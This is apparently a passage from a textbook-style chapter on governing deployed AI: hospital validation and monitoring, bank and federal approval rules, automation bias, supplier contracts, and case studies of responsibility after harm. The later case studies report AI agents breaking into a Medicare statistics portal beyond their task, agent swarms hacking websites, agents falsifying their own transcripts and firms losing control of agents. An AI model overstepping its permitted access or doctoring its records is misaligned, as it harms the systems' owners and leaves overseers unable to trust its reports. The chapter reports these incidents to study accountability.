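The release procedure described earlier also works for a deployer, with some additions. The table applies it to the hospital's triage model.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every AI system in use, including features inside other software | IT and purchasing |
| Risk class | Rank each system by what happens if it is wrong | Clinical safety office |
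| Owner | Name one person who answers for the system's use | Head of the emergency department |
| Local validation | Test it on the hospital's own patients | Analysts who did not choose the product |
| Approval | Sign, with conditions and an expiry date | Medical director |
| Monitoring | Watch results and report problems | Owner, with checks by the safety office |
| Re-approval | Repeat the relevant tests after a change | Analysts, then medical director |
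| Withdrawal | Stop the system, return to the manual procedure, find affected patients | Senior nurse stops it; medical director ends its use |

The hospital cannot compile the inventory from purchasing records alone, because suppliers add AI features to software it already owns and staff use chatbots it did not buy. It has to ask suppliers which features they have switched on, and ask staff which tools they use without punishing them for answering.

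Local validation at a hospital takes at least two stages. Analysts first run the model on old records, which is quick but can mislead, because staff may have added information after the point at which the model would have made its prediction. A model may seem to predict heart attacks well if the file already contains the discharge diagnosis. The hospital should therefore follow with a silent trial, in which the model scores patients as they arrive but nobody treating them sees the scores. This shows how well the model performs with the information available at the time, and how many alerts each shift would get. It can't show how nurses will react to the scores, so the first weeks of real use need close supervision.

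A tool that writes text needs a different test. If the hospital buys a language model to draft discharge letters, doctors can compare a random sample of the letters with the patients' records and count the invented facts and missing medicines. A rating of how well the letters read would miss those errors.

#### Monitoring rare failures

The simplest way to monitor the heart attack alarm is to count the patients it misses, but this is slow. The alarm misses only two or three patients a year at the 0.5 per cent rate found in testing. If the hospital investigated whenever it counted at least five misses in a year, it would have about a 44 per cent chance in any year of failing to notice a software change that had doubled the rate, and about an 11 per cent chance of investigating when nothing had changed.

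The owner should still count misses, since each one deserves an inquiry, but should also watch measures that change faster, such as the share of patients at each urgency level, the number of records with missing data, and how often nurses disagree with the score. If the model rated 12 per cent of patients as urgent last month and 7 per cent this week, something has probably changed, even if nobody has come to harm yet.

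#### Updates and withdrawal

The hospital can keep a fixed set of past cases, with the answers hidden from the supplier, and test the system on them after each update. If an urgent security fix has to go in before the tests finish, the medical director can approve it for a few days, with nurses checking more of the scores by hand.

The hospital also has to prepare to withdraw the model. Nurses who have relied on it for two years may be out of practice at ranking patients themselves, so the hospital needs to rehearse working without it. If the model was wrong for some time before anyone noticed, staff have to find the patients it ranked too low and contact them.

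### How banks check their models

Banks have the most developed practice of this kind because they have long used statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger that wrong or misused models will lead to bad decisions.

Its central idea is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. This takes three things:

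- **Incentives:** the reviewer gains nothing from approving the model.
- **Competence:** the reviewer understands it well enough to find faults.
- **Influence:** managers act on what the reviewer finds.

A reviewer who lacks skill, independence or authority is of little use. A skilled statistician whose bonus depends on the launch may overlook faults, and an independent one can't get faults fixed if nobody listens.

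The guidance generally assigned validation, the formal check on a model, to staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it critically. Validators examined whether the model's design made sense, whether the model kept working as conditions changed, and how its predictions compared with what happened. Banks had to treat purchased models the same way as their own. They were also to review every model at least once a year and keep an inventory that included models under development and recently retired ones.

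Such a process can fail. In January 2012, less than a year after the guidance came out, model reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new way to calculate the risk of a large trading portfolio. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the trading unit had pressed for quick approval and that staff copied data into the model's spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The model was only one of several causes, but the reviewers plainly had too little influence over the people they were checking.

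#### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The regulators wanted to fit the approach to each bank's size, complexity and use of models, according to the letter introducing the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
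| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex ones only, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no part in building or using the model | Depends less on the organisation chart than on how rigorous the review is |

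The Federal Reserve's revised *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for effective challenge by reviewers who have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need makes this impossible, the bank should inform the people concerned of the model's limits and restrict or closely monitor its use. A bank may never see the supplier's code or data for a model it buys, but the regulators still expect someone to validate the model and check its results over time.

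The new text is explicitly not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Some of this is sensible, since annual reviews of trivial models take time away from checking important ones. The looser wording on who validates models is riskier. Although the rigour of a review matters most, outsiders can more easily check whether the validator reports to the head of lending.

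#### Generative AI

The revised guidance covers ordinary machine learning, such as a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. It leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents. In a footnote, the regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to work out suitable controls. The 2011 guidance did not fit such systems well either, because it covered only methods that produce numbers. The OCC (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

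State regulators acted next. They supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The OCC (2026) then issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November. It covers generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. Examiners are to consider the consequences of a system failing, how much power the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This is a good rule for hospitals too, where people tend to worry most about the most advanced software.

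Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists practices that banks may adopt under the framework, including a complete inventory, named owners, approval at important stages and reassessment after any material change. The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank could still deploy an AI customer service agent without the independent validation that its loan model would normally get.

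### Who approves AI in US federal agencies

Federal agencies have firmer rules. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent them a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, that sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who gets a benefit or how a patient is diagnosed. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum requirements.

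Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, likely effects and costs. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can send the model questions and study its answers, or give the supplier test data and collect the results. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system then reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs.

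OMB wants agencies to give this job to an official at the lowest appropriate level, preferably someone who answers for the programme's results. That official knows the work but also wants the system to go ahead. The reviewer provides some balance but can only comment.

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement, and the officer can't delegate this power. The officer must state in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, and must confirm each waiver every year. The agency reports waivers to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them. Some agencies have added their own limits. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the Chief AI Officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can suspend or end uses that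 fall short, according to National Law Review. A weakness is that the officer who can waive the safeguards is also responsible for promoting AI.

#### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results among the 28 agencies it contacted. The VA filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems and withdrew four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its published inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces.

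Waivers were rare, perhaps because agencies can avoid the requirements more easily by classifying a system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. These particular changes may be justified, since much of what an office assistant does affects nobody's rights.

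More worryingly, high-impact uses made up 12 per cent of the roughly 3,600 that agencies reported for 2025, down from about 16 per cent in the equivalent categories a year earlier. In another 110 cases, agencies decided that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes didn't qualify. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said that many of these agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

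Whether hiring software counts as high-impact depends on those two words. OMB's list includes screening job applicants. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. That advice makes sense if officials form their own view of each applicant. But if they mostly accept the software's ranking, the software is making the decision, regardless of what is written on the form.

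### When a human overseer is a real check

Psychologists have studied this habit of deferring to machines, known as automation bias, for decades. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform tasks in a simple flight simulator. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those working from the instruments alone. Many also followed the aid when it gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted.

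Students in a simulator have little at stake, but experienced professionals also follow wrong automated advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse on the images with wrong suggestions, though the most experienced were affected least.

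Explanations of a model's predictions may not help much. In an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians diagnosed patients less accurately when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not reliably restore their accuracy.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. An overseer can therefore trust a system too much at first and too little after one notorious error, regardless of whether the system is right about the case at hand.

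The person checking a system needs at least four things:

- **Authority.** The nurse can change a patient's rank without asking a manager. The OCC's framework makes a similar point about staff who supervise a system as it runs, who should have the practical ability to step in as well as permission.
- **Time.** A loan officer who must confirm 300 refusals in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, which is barely enough to open the file.
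- **Information.** The nurse needs something the model did not have, such as the patient's appearance and answers, and should know where the model tends to fail.
- **Freedom to disagree.** If overruling the score requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, staff will learn to click.

The last of these is the easiest to damage by accident. A manager who publishes how often each nurse disagrees with the model, perhaps only to monitor the model, pressures all the nurses to match the average.

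An organisation can test whether its overseers catch mistakes. In a training exercise, a hospital could give its nurses 100 past cases, with the wrong score on 20 of them. If the nurses accept 96 per cent of the correct scores and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, they are hardly checking. The rate at which nurses disagree with the model in daily work is much harder to interpret, since a low rate could mean that the model is good or that nobody is paying attention.

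One possible remedy is to have the nurse record a provisional rank before seeing the score. The hospital then gets two separate opinions, and a doctor sees the patient if the two differ widely. This takes longer, so a busy department might do it only for patients with dangerous symptoms.

If the organisation can't provide these conditions, for example because an agent makes thousands of small decisions an hour, it should approve the system as an automated one and demand better test results. It shouldn't count a person watching a screen as a safeguard, because the approval would then rest on a check that doesn't happen, and that person would be an obvious one to blame.

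### What the contract should settle

A deployer can do most of this only if the supplier cooperates, so it needs to settle the details of that cooperation before it signs the contract, while it can still decline.

| Subject | What the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|
| Version | An exact identifier for the model it tested, and no silent replacement |
| Changes | Written notice, a description of the change, and continued access to the old version during testing |
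| Testing | Permission to test the product, keep the results and share them with regulators and other hospitals |
| Audit | Recent independent reports on the relevant version, answers to follow-up questions, and a right to inspect after a serious incident |
| Records | Logs that show which version produced each score, kept for an agreed period |
| Incidents | A deadline for warning the hospital about faults found anywhere, including at other customers |
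| Data | No use of patient data to train the supplier's products without permission |
| Exit | The return of the hospital's data and help with moving to another system |

OMB gives federal agencies similar advice on some of these points. It recommends contract terms that protect government data, prevent suppliers from training commercial products on it without express permission, and make it easier to change supplier. It also suggests checking that suppliers haven't trained their systems on the test data.

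The notice period has to be long enough for the hospital's own procedure. If analysts need three weeks to repeat their tests and the medical director needs another week to decide, 14 days' notice is too short. The contract should also define which changes count as significant. It could use the test in OMB's memorandum, under which a modification is significant if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A supplier can't know which changes matter on a particular ward, so the hospital, like an outside auditor, should get a short notice of every change and decide what to retest.

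Audit rights are hard to use, even though they are easy to write into a contract. Few hospitals have anyone who could inspect a language model, and a developer with thousands of customers can't let each of them send a team. For routine assurance, an independent audit that all customers can read makes more sense, if it covers the version the hospital uses. The hospital should keep its right to inspect for cases where a general report isn't enough, such as when a patient has died and nobody can explain the score.

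If the product builder rents its model from another company, it needs the same promises from that company. Without them, the builder may learn of a change to the model only when its customers complain.

A large bank can negotiate these terms, but a clinic with ten staff will probably have to accept the supplier's standard ones. Clinics can do better by buying jointly or by relying on a regional hospital that has already tested the same version on similar patients. If the supplier still won't give notice of changes, the clinic can use the product for work where mistakes are easy to spot and correct, such as drafting appointment letters, and not for deciding who sees a doctor first.

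## Finding who is responsible after harm

Suppose the hospital took most of these precautions, but the triage model still gave a woman with a heart attack a low priority, and she died in the waiting room on 9 April. Her family, the inspectors and the hospital's managers all want to know who was responsible. It may well be wrong to say that the nurse on duty should have noticed, although that is the easiest answer.

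### How to trace responsibility

An investigator can work through four steps:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Date each decision.
3. List who knew what, and who could have stopped the harm.
4. Separate cause, fault and legal liability.

Many systems overwrite their logs within weeks, so on the first day the investigator should copy the logs, messages, settings and model version, switch off automatic deletion, and ask the supplier in writing to do the same. Someone outside the department under investigation should keep the copies. If an AI agent was involved, it must not have access to them, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

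The next two steps fit in one table. At the hospital it might look like this:

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The supplier emailed notice of an update | Purchasing office | Purchasing, by telling the analysts |
| 10 March | The update went live without a new test | IT department | IT, by asking whether anyone had approved it |
| 24 March | A nurse reported two strangely low scores | The nurse's manager | The manager, by telling the senior nurse on shift, who could stop the model |
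| 2 April | The safety office put the report on the agenda for May | Safety office | Safety office |
| 9 April | The patient died | Nurse on duty, who had seen only the score | Nurse on duty, with a minute per patient |

The investigator should fill in the third column from messages and logs before interviewing anyone, because people who know the outcome tend to remember either that they foresaw it or that nobody could have.

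Analysts can establish the cause by running both versions of the model on the woman's record. If the old version ranks her as urgent and the new one doesn't, the update helped cause the delay. Doctors then have to judge whether earlier treatment would have saved her.

Fault depends on what each person should have done with what they knew. The clerk who filed the supplier's notice may not have known that it mattered. If so, more of the fault lies with whoever decided that such notices should go to the purchasing office. Legal liability is simpler, because the hospital normally has to pay for negligence by any of its staff, even if nobody can agree who was most at fault. It may recover some of the money from the supplier if the contract allows it.

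### Two governments and their benefit systems

#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm through simple arithmetic. From 2015, the government compared the earnings people on benefits reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and lawfully claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

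Officials at the Department of Human Services designed the scheme and ministers approved it. Lawyers at another department had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet left this out. Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, took the proposal to the cabinet as a minister. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that he had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

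The warnings continued in 2017, when a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told the head of the department that the debts were wrong. The same year, a tribunal member began ruling against individual debts. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, the department could lose cases without public attention and keep using averaging. It relied on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful.

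By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers funded all of this. The public service commission found that 12 officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could penalise only those who still worked for the government. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

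#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, often had to repay a whole year's childcare allowance. This could be tens of thousands of euros, and some parents lost their homes.

From 2013 the authority also used a model that learned from past cases to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who checked the applications could not see why it had chosen them. The model only selected families for checks, but the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law ruined them, and the courts accepted that reading for years.

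Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and judges for what it called "unprecedented injustice". The cabinet resigned the next month, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

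By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each receives at least €30,000. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating them.

### Four companies

#### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This contradicted another page on the website, and the airline refused a refund.

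Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer named Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled in February 2024 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it did not establish who at Air Canada had approved or tested the chatbot. The case was simple partly because Moffatt had kept a screenshot.

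#### Uber's test car

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software kept changing how it classified her, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the immediate cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its drivers, who were likely to lose concentration while monitoring a car that usually drove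 itself. Five days before the crash, an operations manager, Robbie Miller, emailed executives to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents.

Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum, and in 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but so were the people who had removed the second crew member and disabled the automatic emergency braking, and none of them faced charges. The case is an unusually clear example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

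#### Tesla's Autopilot

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal 2019 crash between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. McGee was driving with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone. He reached for it with his foot on the accelerator and drove through a junction into a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

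Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In 2017, after an earlier death, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable roads. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla therefore owed about $42.6 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla had said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

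The case also shows why an investigator should secure the records first. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have important data from the moments before the crash. The plaintiffs' expert recovered the data from the car's own computer and found signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

#### Grok

xAI has had to explain harmful output from its chatbot Grok several times. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions, but did not name the person who had made it or explain why one employee could. It promised to publish the instructions, require a review of each change and monitor Grok around the clock.

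Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, the social network owned by the same company. xAI apologised and explained that an update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok imitate users' extremist posts. This explanation covers the technical cause, but not who approved the update, what tests they had seen, or why the reviews and monitoring promised in May took most of a day to stop it.

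Around New Year 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Elon Musk warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Some users deserved them, but xAI had built and released the feature. Several news outlets also quoted an apology that Grok had generated at a user's request. A statement that a model generates about its own behaviour needs checking like any other output, and it can't replace an account from the people who approved the feature.

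Regulators acted faster than they had in 2025. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X restricted the image tool within about two weeks of the outcry, which suggests it could have done so before the launch.

### An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI research team asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to study public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme,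 and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke in | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing old runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public | Nobody at the agency read it that day |
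| 11 September | Agency staff found the email in a daily sweep | The agency's security team |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness | The national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | Word reached the prime minister's office | Senior government |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

The prime minister's office heard about the break-in 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of that delay. For up to 54 days it seems not to have known about the break-in, which was a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Services Australia. Someone made that decision, and the documents do not explain it. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it. Services Australia was responsible for having a weak portal, but it could not fix a fault it didn't know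 about.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, prepared by the prime minister's own department (PM&C), judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. OpenAI could have telephoned, or written to the national cyber security centre, though it may have had trouble finding the right contact at a foreign agency. The review also criticised the government, whose procedures for dealing with malicious hackers did not suit an incident of this kind, and recommended that ministers consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

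OpenAI was also slow to disclose other incidents. Nolan (2026) reports for Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

#### Apology without a penalty

OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some specialists wanted the company charged. Albanese had asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the police, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). In November a reporter asked him whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

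The law may make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. A researcher who asked an agent about medical spending may not meet those conditions. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government now plans an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model. Prosecutors would then argue about testing and monitoring, for which there should be records, rather than intent.

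### Can a company blame its agent?

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a California civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The law therefore falls well short of strict liability. For example, a company can't argue that its AI agent chose to hack a server, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to do so, which is close to Matthias's original point about learning machines.

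Two suits over the Hugging Face breach may show how much difference this makes.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on the new section to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

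LASST has at least two difficulties. It is not the company that the agents hacked, so the court may have to decide whether it can sue. Removing a defence also does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings in May and June will matter to this claim, but a judge will have to decide whether knowing that agents had reached the internet is close enough to knowing that they would attack Hugging Face.

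California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, instead relied on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance in his November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

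This approach avoids most of the argument about what the agents intended, because it concerns the company's own promises and precautions. It may still be slow. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019.

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains unsettled, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

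### The Minab school strike

Nobody outside the US government can yet trace responsibility for the missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, because the Pentagon has not released its findings. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

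That title claims more than the evidence supports. Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, was relaying a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the same investigation, identifies the AI system as Maven, made by the American company Palantir. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

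Both accounts could be true. If Maven correctly displayed an outdated record that marked the building as military, the software worked as designed and people still relied on it too much. To settle the question, investigators would have to publish who approved the target, how long that person had to decide, and whether anyone had told them how old the images were. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

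The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members but delayed a separate intelligence review, according to CNN reporting published in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Until it does, the Minab strike can't be treated as proof that AI did or didn't cause the deaths.

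### Who should bear the cost

Tracing responsibility can take years, but victims need money sooner. The law can require a company to pay only if it was at fault, or it can hold the company strictly liable, which means it must pay for the harm it caused even if it was not at fault.

The choice affects what companies release as well as who pays. Suppose a company expects to earn $250,000 from a tool that has a 3 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $300,000. An extra safeguard would cut the chance to 1 per cent, reducing the expected harm by $200,000, but it would cost $280,000.

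Under a fault rule, a court might well excuse the company for leaving out a safeguard that costs more than it saves. The company would then release the tool, and the victims would bear the expected $300,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the company still wouldn't buy the safeguard, but it would expect to pay $300,000 for harm and earn only $250,000, so it would not release the tool. The economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in 1980. Both rules can encourage sensible precautions, but only strict liability makes a careful company consider the remaining risk when deciding whether to engage in the activity at all.

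In practice, a fault rule is also hard on people harmed by AI, because they have to show what a reasonable developer would have done when few standards exist and the developer holds the evidence. The main argument against strict liability is that a developer earns only part of the benefit of a useful tool. If it has to pay for all of the harm, it may hold back a tool that would do more good than harm.

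| | What the victim must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Harm, its cause and a lack of reasonable care | Evidence is costly, and careful companies leave victims unpaid |
| Strict liability | Harm and its cause | It may discourage useful tools, and a company can't pay more than it has |
| Compulsory insurance, added to either | The same as under the rule it supports | Insurers may exclude or misprice rare disasters |

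A company with $2 billion that risks causing $50 billion of harm can lose only the $2 billion, so neither rule gives it enough reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance can help if insurers charge less to companies with better safeguards, but it weakens the incentive if everyone pays the same premium. Insurers are also wary of AI. In January 2026, US insurers gained access to standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general business policies. Nuclear power offers one possible model for dealing with this. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and then contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers.

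The European Union is moving partway towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product need not prove negligence, but must generally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. This is a good answer to the problem over Tesla's data. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt with the airfare.

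Strict liability seems best suited to agents that harm strangers, such as the owners of a hacked website, who never agreed to the risk and could not test the agent. A fault rule is more reasonable for a hospital whose staff use a model to make difficult judgements, since doctors can do everything right and still lose a patient. Neither rule requires anyone to explain what happened. Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family closed their claim, and the public learned from the NTSB that the car's emergency braking had been disabled.

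### Failures that recur

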